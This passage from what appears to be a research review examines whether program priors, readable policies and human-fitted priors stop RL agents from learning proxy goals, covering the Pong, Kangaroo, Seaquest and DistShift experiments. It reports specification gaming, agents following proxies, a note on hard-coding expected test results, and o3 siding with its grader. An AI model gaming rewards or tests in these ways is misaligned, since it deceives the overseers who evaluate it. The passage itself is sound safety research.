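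On 56 new languages, the resulting network needed almost as few examples as a Bayesian program learner, while a standard network needed about ten times as many. The resulting network took at most two and a half minutes per language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian learner.

The benefits for English were smaller. The researchers trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, then tested whether they gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than similar ungrammatical ones. The distilled prior helped with nested phrases such as "the book on the chair in the room", which resemble the repetition built into the artificial languages. On one test, the two networks scored 73.3% and 73.2% when the items on nesting were left out. A distilled prior seems to help mainly where its operations are relevant, so a prior over drawing programs might do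 little for an agent's goals.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that distillation doesn't give the network a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs the prior against the data however long it learns, whereas distillation only gives the network better starting weights. After distillation, McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each small set of examples for at most 15 passes. When Well, Tarshish and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network's predictions kept improving on the training strings but got worse on new ones.

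They also tested a language in which each string is a number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network correctly predicted where a string should end for up to 38 As but failed on all longer strings. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner found the rule, which works for any length.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, argue instead that such networks learn quickly because early training builds useful circuits, such as counters, and not because it instils a preference for simplicity. Repeating "ab" is a simpler rule than matching the number of As and Bs, but only the second requires a network to count, so on their account practice on languages with the second rule should be more useful.

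These objections matter for an agent that keeps learning from reward. If a bias exists only in the starting weights, millions more games could erase it. The extra loss in the tile experiments avoids this problem as long as training includes it, but if a designer later trained the same agent on reward alone, the bias might not last.

Distillation can also be the first step towards a more accurate copy of human judgment. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a network to imitate a Bayesian model and then trained it further on people's answers. One of their four tasks was the number game, in which people see a few numbers from an unknown set and judge which others belong to it. The predictions for new sets had these correlations with people's answers:

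| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Original Bayesian model | 0.66 |
| Bayesian model with its prior refitted to people | 0.67 |
| Bayesian model with its prior and likelihoods refitted | 0.78 |
| Network trained only on people's answers | 0.54 |
| Network trained on the Bayesian model, then on people's answers | 0.81 |

Refitting the prior made almost no difference, even with a separate weight for each of 5,084 hypotheses. Also changing what each hypothesis predicted helped more. For example, after seeing 66 and 78, the original model gave a probability of 0.53 to "multiples of 6", a pattern that people mostly missed or found less compelling. An important part of human judgment may lie outside the prior, so a designer who fits only the weights of a program prior could still get a poor model of how people generalize. The network could learn the rest from answers to fewer than 200 sets of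 numbers, but only because it started from the Bayesian model.

### Similarity without programs

Human judgments can also change a network's representations without programs or descriptions. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, fitted a large vision model to an existing set of human choices from a task in which people see three images and pick the odd one out. They then used the model to generate choices for many more images and trained other vision models to match those choices. Before this training, one model's representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards, they were closer to those of other animals.

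The change improved generalization as well as agreement with people. When the models classified images after seeing one labelled example of each class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose when the test images came from different subgroups than the training images, and it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

These tests have agreed right answers, so they measure whether a model can recognize a lizard, not what an agent would do after recognizing one. Human-like representations might still remove some proxies. The maze agents that found a yellow line using only the green channel relied on a feature that people don't see as a separate property, and training on similarity judgments might discourage that. But people can see that a yellow gem shares the yellow line's colour and that a red line shares its shape.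 An agent that saw both similarities as people do would still need some other reason to choose between the gem and the red line.

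## Do policies written as programs generalize better than neural ones?

A designer can require a policy to be a program instead of a neural network's weights. For several years, researchers who did this reported that programs transferred to new situations far better than networks did. A later rerun of their experiments suggests that much of the advantage came from other differences in the experimental set-up.

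### How to find a program that acts well

Training can change a network's weights slightly at each step, and its behaviour usually changes slightly too. Programs can't be trained this way, because replacing one condition can make a program that drives well hit a wall. Researchers have therefore developed indirect ways to search for programs.

The method of Verma and colleagues, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), uses a trained network as a teacher. It looks for the program e whose actions differ least from those of the network N over a set H of driving histories:

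distance = Σ ‖e(h) − N(h)‖, summed over every history h in H

In each round, the algorithm tries programs with a structure similar to the current one, tunes their numbers and keeps the closest match. It then has that program drive a lap, records what the network would have done at each moment, and adds these cases to H. They include situations the network never got into, which a program meets when it drifts off the network's usual line. Without this step, twelve hours of search produced no program that could finish the race. Verma and colleagues also had to supply much of the policy's structure themselves. The search failed without their *sketch*, a template specifying that the program should switch between standard feedback controllers.

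*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEAPS, a system that needs no teacher. LEAPS starts with 50,000 random programs for the grid robot Karel. A network learns to compress each program into a list of numbers and reconstruct it, with extra training that places programs close together if they behave alike, so "move, move" should end up near "repeat twice: move". To solve a task, LEAPS samples points in this space, turns them back into programs and runs them, then samples again around the points whose programs earned the most reward. Its prior over programs comes from the random generator, whose programs averaged 18 symbols and never exceeded 44.

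Inala and colleagues (2020) wrote policies as *state machines*, which switch between a few modes of action when simple conditions hold. Rajabpour and colleagues describe one that gets a car out of a parking space between two others. In words, it is roughly this:

```
repeat until clear of the car in front:
    drive forward, steering left, until the car in front is within 0.30
    reverse, steering right, until the car behind is too close
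straighten the car
```

This method also uses a teacher, which finds good loop-free sequences of actions. The student groups those actions into modes and searches for conditions that explain the switches between them. The teacher then looks for new sequences that earn high reward but stay close to what the student can express, and the cycle repeats.

### Early results favoured programs

Verma and colleagues' programs were slower than the neural drivers on the training tracks, taking 1:01 a lap against 0:54 on the easier track and 2:38 against 1:49 on the harder one. But only the programs finished the four unseen tracks, where the neural drivers crashed after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. The programs also coped better with faulty sensors. When the engine-speed and track-position sensors could fail half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network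 drove 21 metres.

Trivedi and colleagues trained on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 squares and tested on grids of 100×100. In two tasks, climbing a staircase and escaping a maze, the programs kept their perfect score of 1.00, while the neural agents scored between 0.00 and 0.04. One of those agents took the whole grid as input and couldn't run on a grid of a different size, so they retrained it on the large one. Its score of zero measures its failure to learn on that grid rather than transfer.

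Participants with only a basic understanding of programming also raised the average reward of LEAPS's weaker programs by 97% with three edits by hand. They knew that the programs were performing badly, so the experiment tested whether they could fix an incompetent program, not whether they could notice that a program had the wrong goal.

### What happened when the networks got a fairer test

For the car races, Rajabpour and colleagues changed the reward. At each moment, the driver earns

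β V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. They lowered β from 1 to 0.5 to produce the cautious drivers described at the start. The success rates of 69% to 100% on unseen tracks leave out the drivers that never learned to complete their training track, which were 17 of 30 on the easier track and 11 of 15 on the harder one. The figure of 100% therefore rests on four drivers. They weren't simply crawling round, though. On one unseen track they averaged 2:46 a lap, compared with 3:19 for the program.

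In Karel, the programs can check only whether the squares ahead, left and right are clear and whether a marker lies underfoot. Trivedi and colleagues had tried a network with these narrow inputs too, but it had a built-in memory that made it harder to train. Rajabpour and colleagues used a small network without one and added the robot's last action to its inputs. The robot needs this because a square on the staircase looks the same on the way up as on the way down. These are the average scores:

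| Task | Program, small grid | Program, 100×100 | Network, small grid | Network, 100×100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb a staircase | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add to existing markers | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect from four corners | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect from every square | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The network did at least as well as the programs in every case. This comparison also isn't entirely even, since Rajabpour and colleagues tuned the network's settings carefully but took the programs' scores from the 2021 paper. Still, the network's perfect scores on large grids show that these tasks don't need a program.

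The programs' best result came from parking, where the gap between the parked cars was 12 to 13.5 units in training and 11 to 12 in the test. The networks' success rate fell from 0.86 to 0.18, while the state machines' fell only from 0.26 to 0.16, so the networks still did slightly better on average in the tight spaces. The state machines do better, though, if a designer keeps only the policies that succeed from all 100 starting positions in training. Six of the 15 networks qualify, but none of them succeeded from every starting position in the test. Two of the 30 state machines qualify, and both did. If this pattern held with more than two machines, success in training would be a much better guide to a program's reliability than to a network's.

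Rajabpour and colleagues also proposed a task that should suit programs, a maze with wide corridors where following a wall doesn't work. They had a language model write and revise Python programs, and after 21 rounds it produced *breadth-first search*, a standard algorithm that explores every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. The program scored 1.00 on the 20×20 training mazes and on 100×100 mazes, while a network with a memory scored about 0.1 on both. But the program reads the full wall map and the goal's position, whereas the task as they describe it lets an agent sense only the squares around it. The result shows that an algorithm can work at any size, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing the policy as a program, because the inputs differed.

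### Fewer inputs, fewer proxies

Rajabpour and colleagues attribute much of the programs' apparent advantage to the programs using fewer inputs and optimizing the training reward less thoroughly.

A network that receives 29 sensor readings can learn to rely on any that happen to correlate with the right action in training, while Verma and colleagues' acceleration program reads only two. In the Karel mazes, a robot that senses only neighbouring squares can learn to follow the right-hand wall, which works in a maze of any size. A robot that sees the whole grid can learn many more patterns, some of which hold only in small mazes.

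An input that the agent never receives can't become a proxy. For instance, the mouse that learned to run to the top right corner would have found that harder to learn without information about its location. But someone has to choose what to hide, and a designer who already suspects that location is a problem could instead move the cheese around during training. Hiding inputs also wouldn't have helped much in CoinRun, because an agent needs to see very little to keep moving right.

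A preference for short programs automatically keeps the number of inputs small, since each input a program uses adds to its length. It doesn't determine which inputs remain, because a program that uses the end wall is as short as one that uses the coin.

The effect of optimizing less is more speculative. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that program search would lose its advantage in the car races if it found faster programs for the training tracks, but they didn't test this. Their remedy also changed the drivers' reward. If the designer wanted the fastest possible laps, the cautious drivers transferred better because they had learned a slightly different goal.

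Like the lap times, the Karel and parking scores measure capability and don't show whether programs generalize towards the intended goal. Researchers could test that by putting a second object beside the maze's goal marker throughout training, then separating the two and seeing which one each policy approaches. A program could fail this test too, since readable agents can learn proxies.

### When a language model writes the policy

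The early methods began with random programs, so they could need tens of millions of runs to solve a Karel task. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, had GPT-4 write the first candidates from a description of the task, and a search algorithm then improved them. They reasoned that people are interested in only a limited set of programs, and that a model trained on human text should write programs from roughly that set. Used this way, GPT-4 is close to a human-fitted program prior.

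In one of the hardest tasks, the robot has to pick up a marker to open a door, then put it down on another marker in the next room. Most earlier methods got stuck at about half the available reward, even after trying a million candidate programs. In the example that Liu and colleagues examined, GPT-4's first attempt had one stage for each room, though it navigated badly. Starting from programs like this, their search converged within about 500,000 candidates.

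Newer models need far less trial and error. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of each environment and had it write and revise a policy. The resulting programs beat standard reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks, including StarCraft battles, gridworlds and landing a spacecraft. In a gridworld with a locked door, Codex reached the target success rate after 1,789 steps of experience, compared with 400,000 for DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns its own model of the environment.

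These programs often failed when the environment changed. Zhang and colleagues ran them in new versions of two tasks, then let Codex revise each program once. For the revision, Codex could read the new environment's code but couldn't run anything in it:

| New version | Original program | After one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles, 16×16 grid instead of 8×8 | 84% | 100% |
| Avoiding obstacles, 6×6 grid, randomized | 15% | 100% |
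| Avoiding obstacles, 5×5 grid, randomized | 19% | 100% |
| StarCraft, 10 units against 11 instead of 8 against 9 | Could not run | 94% |
| StarCraft, 5 against 6 | Could not run | 14% |
| StarCraft, 27 against 30 | Could not run | 0% |

The table has no neural agents, so it can't show which kind of policy transfers better. It does show that a policy written as explicit code can still depend on details of the environment it was written for. In the gridworld, the language model's ability to rewrite the code transferred much better than the code itself. Rewriting helps only if someone notices the environment has changed before the old program does harm.

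Access to source code can also make the right goal easier to learn. CoinRun's code specifies that touching the coin earns the reward, wherever the coin is, so a coding agent wouldn't have to infer this from levels in which the coin never moves. The improvement would come from extra information rather than a better prior, and that information is available only where the reward is written down. Zhang and colleagues also tried withholding the source code, which made little difference on most of the 16 tasks, but Codex still received a description of each task, so the goal was always specified.

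### Longer games and stated goals

The most capable of these policies are long. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026), coding agents developed a C program to play Craftax, a survival game with nine floors. The program reached the last floor in 50% of 2,048 unseen worlds, and a later version beat the final boss in 28%.

During development, Gallego found that a revision could help the program reach the next floor while making it less likely to reach the last one. Suppose one version reaches the next floor 90% of the time but arrives so depleted that it reaches the last floor from there only 20% of the time. Its overall success rate is 18%. A version that reaches the next floor 80% of the time and the last floor from there 50% of the time has an overall success rate of 40%. Progress to the next floor was a misleading proxy for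 what the developer wanted. The simulator let the agents detect this by saving a game midway, playing it to the end with each version and comparing the results.

Gallego then separated the program's skills, such as mapping and crafting, from its strategy. The strategy alone has 149 prioritized rules and 152 helper definitions, so it would take some time to read. Next, coding agents wrote a translator that turns a stated goal into new rules. A goal might be to visit floor 1, return to the surface and collect six pieces of coal. The agents developed the translator on goals with two to four stages, but the rules it wrote also completed 67% of test goals with seven or eight stages. The original strategy, with only the goal's limits on spending resources added, completed 17%. The goal is a short text that a person can check even if the skills are too long to read. But the user has to state the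 goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether a program prior would infer it correctly.

### Writing down the world instead

A language model can also write a *code world model*, a program that predicts what happens after each action. A planning algorithm then tries out sequences of moves in that program and picks the best. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in English and records of five games, and it wrote the rules in Python. Their system checked the code against the recorded moves and sent any errors back for correction. In nine of ten games, a planner using the finished code did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when Gemini chose moves directly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that a planner using a language model's code beat that model 29–1 at Connect Four.

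In gin rummy, which has an elaborate scoring procedure, the code still got more than a fifth of new moves wrong after 500 calls to the language model. In Hand of War, a card game invented for the study, the code reproduced every recorded move but got about 2% of new ones wrong. The recorded games fit more than one set of rules, just as the CoinRun levels fit more than one goal.

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) adds a preference for simplicity to this approach. A coding agent plays unfamiliar games, keeps a Python model of each one and checks the model against all its observations. It also rewrites the model using simpler abstractions, as a practical substitute for minimizing description length. Rodionov considers the results on 25 games preliminary evidence that such models are promising.

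A code world model usually has a separate reward function, so a person could check the goal without following the planner's calculations. That function can still be wrong if the language model had to infer it from examples.

### What programs still can't do well

Requiring a program hurts performance most in tasks that need fine physical control. On standard datasets of simulated walking and running, Zhang and colleagues' programs averaged 60 points, compared with 81 for the best reinforcement learning method. On tasks that involved manipulating objects with a robotic hand, the programs averaged 17, compared with 35 for a network that simply imitated the recorded actions.

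For one of the running tasks, Codex had only ten recorded runs, and it wrote a program that predicts each action by a form of regression on them. The program performed about as well as the recorded runs, but a reader would learn little from it about how the simulated animal moves, because the behaviour depends on the fitted numbers. A general-purpose language such as Python allows policies like this, so requiring code doesn't guarantee a readable policy. A small domain-specific language can rule them out, but it also rules out useful programs. Karel's language, for example, has no variables, so its programs can't keep a count or remember a location.

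Most of these programs also depend on someone else to identify the objects around them. Verma and colleagues' driving programs received sensor readings, and Gallego's program received a map with the creatures and items already labelled. Lehrach and colleagues leave games with visual interfaces to future work. This help matters for robots that have to use cameras. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes CaP-X, a project that tested twelve leading language models on writing programs for robots. The models' success rate fell sharply when they had to work without human-designed abstractions.

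## Can a policy people can read still pursue the wrong goal?

Yes, and the clearest case comes from the video game Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that choose actions using named objects, such as "ball" and "player", so that a person can trace each decision. In Pong, these agents learned to rely on the wrong object. Ordinary neural agents had the same fault, but they scored so well that nobody had reason to suspect it.

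### From objects to actions

The agents, called SCoBots, turn the screen into an action in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects in the latest frames, with each one's type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
2. A relation extractor applies a fixed set of functions to these objects. One function gives the distance between two objects along one axis, for example, and another gives an object's speed.
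3. An action selector uses the resulting numbers to choose what to do.

The action selector starts as a small neural network that learns from reward. A second algorithm then copies it into a *decision tree*, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. In a skiing game, one tree steered right because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left-hand flag was more than 15 pixels.

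SCoBots, which are restricted to named concepts, generally did about as well across nine Atari games as deep agents, which take only pixels as input. In Pong, where the best possible score is 21, SCoBots averaged 17.2 and deep agents 16.4.

The vocabulary affected the trees more than the networks. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six games, while agents that kept the neural action selector did significantly worse in only one. A network can compute a distance from two positions, but a tree that checks one number at a time needs distance as a built-in operation.

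### Watching the wrong paddle

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The agent's tree based its moves on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and it largely ignored the ball. This seemed strange, but the researchers found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of play, the two heights had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may have been the more reliable guide to where the ball was.

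Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the readable agents and the deep ones fell to the level of random play. The researchers had also produced *importance maps* for the deep agents, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network's decisions. The maps highlighted the player, the ball and the opponent, all of which a good player would watch, but didn't reveal that the agents were relying on the opponent to locate the ball.

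Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, but the test with the invisible opponent can't rule out a capability failure, because an agent that loses an input it depends on will play badly whatever its goal. Their second variant of the game is a better test because the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball. An agent whose proxy goal is to keep level with the opponent should then line up with the motionless paddle and miss the ball. Many policies did badly in this variant, but a low score doesn't show whether they missed because they were lining up with the paddle.

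To fix the problem, the researchers deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents. These averaged 17.5 in the normal game and could also play against the invisible opponent. They could win with steep shots that it had trouble reaching, so they didn't need to see it. The researchers also removed some other inputs and actions that they considered unimportant, so these results don't isolate the effect of removing the opponent.

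Human concepts therefore didn't prevent the policy from learning the proxy. "Opponent" is as ordinary a word as "ball", and rules about the two are equally short. Reading the tree revealed the proxy, but correcting it took people who already knew that Pong is about hitting the ball.

However, this doesn't test a program prior. The neural action selector had learned to rely on the opponent before the tree was built, and the tree only copied it. The language determined which features the network received, but no preference for short or natural rules affected how the network used them. No one fitted the language's weights to human judgments either. A prior fitted that way might well have favoured the ball, since most people explaining Pong would mention hitting the ball and few would mention matching the opponent's height.

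The proxy should have been easier to avoid in Pong than in CoinRun. The opponent lags behind the ball, so training contained many moments when the opponent and ball were at slightly different heights. These moments distinguished following the ball from following the opponent to some extent, but an agent that followed the opponent still won most of its points, so they did little to correct it.

### When the reward is wrong

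Delfosse and colleagues found a different problem in Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo must climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. The game also awards points for punching monkeys, and according to the researchers an agent can earn more that way than by climbing. Their agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and fight. SCoBots without human guidance averaged 2,777 points, close to a human player's 3,035, but they didn't complete the level. When the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, the agents completed it every time.

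The Kangaroo agent's behavior is specification gaming, because the game's points rewarded something other than the rescue. Better inputs wouldn't have helped, since the agent was already pursuing the points accurately. In Pong, the reward was correct, and the agent needed different inputs or training situations. People can spot either problem in a readable policy, but they still have to work out which one it is, because the remedies are different.

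The Kangaroo results are somewhat ambiguous. The agents with the extra reward also earned more of the game's own points, averaging 4,050, so the unguided agents hadn't found the highest-scoring way to play. They may have failed partly because they never learned how many points climbing could earn. Each average comes from only three training runs, and the unguided agents' scores varied widely.

### Fixing a policy by editing it

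If a policy is a program, people may be able to correct it without retraining. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* with INTERPRETER, a method that copies a trained network into a decision tree and prints the tree as Python code. Each test in the tree compares one value, or the difference between two values, with a fixed number. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the networks on six of eight Atari games.

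Their program for Pong has six conditions, and five of them concern the ball. The sixth is in this branch, with the names and actions slightly simplified:

```
if ball.x <= 0.05:
    if opponent.y <= 0.25:
        go down
    else:
        go up
```

The first line checks whether the ball is towards the opponent's side of the screen. If it is, the program chooses where to move based on the opponent's position. Kohler and colleagues replaced "opponent.y" with "ball.y" and changed nothing else. The edited program played the normal game as well as the original, and it no longer did worse when the opponent stood still.

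The repair took very little effort compared with training a new agent, but two of the editors had worked on the earlier Pong study and knew what to look for. A reader without that knowledge could easily approve the original branch, because watching the opponent while the ball is far away sounds like good tactics. The rule is suspicious because the opponent follows the ball, but a reader can't learn that from the program's text, which shows only that the program uses the opponent's position.

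Kohler and colleagues made a similar edit in Seaquest, a submarine game whose manual tells players to rescue divers. The agents had learned to shoot enemies, which earns points, and rarely brought the divers they had collected to the surface. As in Kangaroo, the fault was in the reward. The researchers added one rule at the top of the program to send the submarine up when it had a diver. The share of games in which it saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. This measure doesn't show how well the edited program did at collecting many divers.

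### A tree that learned to follow the wall

The trees for Pong copied neural networks, so their mistakes may have come from the networks. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoided copying a network in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. Their method, SYMPOL, adjusts the questions and actions in a decision tree directly to earn more reward. A neural network estimates future reward during training, but the tree alone chooses the actions.

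One test used DistShift, a gridworld in which an agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava. The agent's policy was a decision tree that could check what was on each square in a 3×3 view. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent solved this task consistently, but its tree contained a different rule from the intended one. The agent avoided lava and kept an empty square on its left, which in practice meant following a wall that happened to lead to the goal.

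The researchers predicted from the tree that the agent hadn't learned the task. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did neural agents trained on the same levels. They then trained a new tree with the goal and lava in random positions. That tree checked for the goal square and moved the agent into it.

SYMPOL's tree learned a proxy even though its questions were about things people can name, such as lava and walls. Readable questions were evidently not enough, and little else favoured the intended goal. The researchers limited the tree's depth but didn't otherwise reward short trees, and they didn't weight the possible questions by how natural people find them.

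It is also unclear how much reading the tree contributed to the repair. DistShift's designers built it to test for this kind of failure, and a goal that never moves is an obvious thing to vary. Randomizing the positions would probably have helped a neural agent too, as moving the coin did in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments. The readable policy did let the researchers diagnose the problem before they built any test levels, an advantage that would matter more where test situations are expensive or dangerous to create.

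### Does "ball" always mean the ball?

So far, the names in these policies have meant what they appear to mean. Delfosse et al. and Kohler et al. read object positions from the game's memory, where they are almost exactly right. An agent with a camera needs a learned detector to find the ball, and the detector can make mistakes.

Delfosse and colleagues simulated a poor detector by hiding each object 5% of the time and adding random errors, typically of about 3 pixels, to its position. Agents trained with these errors did about as well as those trained without them in every game except Kangaroo. But these agents had a neural action selector, so the test doesn't show how well the readable trees would perform. Random errors are also the mildest kind, because they don't favour any particular wrong rule. If a detector regularly mistook some other moving object for the ball, a policy could appear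 to follow the ball when read but actually follow the other object.

A subtler problem is *concept leakage*, in which a value with a familiar name carries extra information. Suppose a designer trains a detector and an action selector together, and the detector reports the ball's height as 0.5312. The first two digits might give the height while the last two encode the opponent's position. If this helped the agent earn reward, training would encourage it. A reader would see a policy that uses only the ball, and deleting the opponent from the list of objects wouldn't stop it from influencing the agent's actions.

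SCoBots avoid this by separating object extraction from learning to play and by using fixed formulas for the relations. Some other designs are less strict. Delfosse and colleagues mention a design by Zabounidis and others for teams of agents, in which an optional channel passes unnamed information straight to the part that chooses actions. In designs with learned detectors, one check would be to move the opponent while keeping the ball still and see whether the ball's reported height changes.

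Some readable policies use inputs that have no meaningful names. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) copied an agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man into a decision tree. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers, labelled F1 to F16, that a neural network computes from the screen. In one example, F13 is 6.81, which is more than 0.81, so the reader takes the right-hand branch. Two more comparisons lead to action 7. The reader can follow these steps but can't tell from them whether the agent is chasing fruit or running from a ghost. When the researchers had a language model explain the decision in English, it mostly restated the comparisons. They acknowledge the missing meanings as a limitation and hope to name the features in future work.

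### Is the program the same as the agent?

Copying a network into a program, or *distilling* it, usually changes its behaviour. Marton and colleagues measured how much performance this can cost. The table gives average rewards, and higher is better:

| Task | Neural network | Tree copied from the network | Tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Drive a car up a hill | 95 | 96 | 94 |
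| Swing up a pendulum | −191 | −854 | −323 |
| Land a spacecraft | 241 | −150 | −57 |

The copies did well on the first two tasks and very badly on the others, even though they averaged almost 300 nodes across the experiments, compared with about 50 for the directly trained trees. Kohler and colleagues copied networks more successfully in Atari games, partly because their trees could test the difference between two values. When they limited the trees to testing single values, none came close to the networks' performance in those games.

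A copy can choose the same action as the original agent in most states and still get very different results. Qian and colleagues copied a spacecraft-landing agent into a tree that matched the agent's action in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its reward. A simpler statistical model matched the agent's action in 73% of states and earned almost twice the agent's reward. One wrong action near the ground can matter more than many harmless ones higher up, and an early mistake can take the copy into states the original agent never visited.

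When a program copies a network imperfectly, the safety risk depends on which of the two the designer deploys. If the designer deploys the program, a poor copy performs badly, but its text still describes the policy that is running. If the designer deploys the network and keeps the program as an explanation, the network could pursue a proxy goal that the program doesn't show. The states where the two disagree then need checking, and new situations may contain many more of them than the training data did.

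Even a reader who has the right program may see only part of it. Qian and colleagues shortened the trees in their illustrations to three levels of questions so that people could read them, but their scores come from the full trees. An omitted question could reveal a proxy.

A program can also match a policy perfectly without expressing the idea behind it. Kohler and colleagues used a program to copy a human expert's schedule for fertilizing maize, which applies set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program chose the same amounts every time. But where the expert counts days, the program's first condition subtracts the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen and checks whether the result is below −17.5. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program relied on sensible factors, but that doesn't show that the rule would work in other conditions. If the usual relationship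 between nitrogen and time changed, the program and the schedule could give different answers.

### Can people find the mistake?

Even if the names are accurate and the program is exactly what the agent runs, someone still has to read it and imagine a situation in which it would do the wrong thing. People were bad at this in the capture-the-flag study by Siu and colleagues. The researchers suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, instead of considering every plan the specification allowed. A person checking an agent's policy could likewise stop after confirming that it works in familiar levels, where a proxy goal works too.

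People weren't significantly more accurate when they read a specification as a decision tree rather than as a formula. Those who knew formal logic scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident when right and when wrong. So a designer couldn't safely rely on an expert's confidence when checking a policy.

Familiar names may add to the problem. Siu and colleagues describe experiments by Vinter and others in which trained computer scientists read formal specifications. When a specification mentioned real-world things, the readers tended to reason from what they knew about those things instead of from the stated logic. A rule that mentions a coin could similarly lead people to assume the agent wants the coin.

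Most studies of readable policies give people an easier task than finding a flaw. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) showed people a robot's view of the road along with short logical rules taken from its network, and asked which of two ways the robot would steer. People did better than chance, though the paper describes the experiment as minimal. Qian and colleagues had 50 people trace a tree by hand in four game states and then rate their trust in it. Both tasks test whether people can predict the next action, and someone could do that perfectly without realizing the agent has the wrong goal.

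Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four kinds of policy for Pong. The participants rated INTERPRETER's programs the easiest to understand and trust. But the instructions said they didn't have to read the policies carefully, and the survey didn't ask them to find anything wrong. The ratings therefore measure how readable a policy looks, and looking readable could even be a disadvantage if it makes people less careful.

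Other researchers measure readability without asking people to judge it. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) uses the time and memory a policy needs to run, though it cites Zachary Lipton's argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts the endpoints of a tree. It found that removing some branches can simplify a policy without immediately reducing its reward, but it notes that controlled studies with people are still necessary. Neither measure can distinguish the original Pong program from the repaired one, because replacing "opponent.y" with "ball.y" leaves the program the same size and barely affects its speed.

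A program's length matters more when a language model writes it. If the model writes the expected test results into a ten-line function, a careful reader will probably notice. Hard-coded results would be much harder to find in a program as long as Gallego's for Craftax. A reviewer of such a program needs a way to decide which parts to read, and a proxy goal may be in a part that looks routine.

### Has anyone tried a human-fitted prior?

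No published experiment seems to have tested program-based agents with a human-fitted prior on a task like CoinRun. The SYMPOL experiment in DistShift comes closest, because the tree itself learned from reward and the researchers then moved the goal. It is one clear case of a readable policy learning a proxy, and neural agents failed in the same way. It doesn't show whether readable policies learn proxies less often than neural ones, or whether weighting the tree's questions by human judgments would have changed the result.

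Such weights might have helped only partly. People would probably describe the task as reaching the goal square and avoiding the lava, so a human-fitted prior should favour trees that check for the goal. But the agent sees only a few squares at a time, so it also needs a rule for when the goal is out of sight, and following the wall is a natural one. An agent could therefore learn to enter the goal whenever it came into view and still get stuck following a wall that no longer led there.

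## Could people's judgments of plausibility replace the network's own bias?

Programmatic policies avoid a network's bias by not using a network, at least when the agent acts. Paul Christiano's 2020 scheme keeps the networks, but people score written hypotheses and so determine which explanation of the training data is applied to new cases. The networks would only copy those judgments, at a scale people couldn't manage themselves.

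### Why would a network's prior be dangerous?

When several functions fit the training data, the one a network learns depends on details such as whether training penalizes large weights. Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, points out that none of these details brings the network close to what a person would believe after learning from the same data. Networks therefore need more data than they should. He argues that the mismatch is also a safety problem, for two reasons.

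Suppose a model earns reward when people judge its answers correct. On questions people can check, "give the true answer" and "give the answer that looks best to the people checking" earn the same reward, but the two goals can produce different answers on questions nobody can check. The second is therefore a proxy goal. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains that it may also be simpler, because it involves only information that people can verify. OpenAI's o3 sided more and more with its supposed grader as training went on, which is consistent with a model learning the proxy, though that experiment didn't test whether simplicity was the cause.

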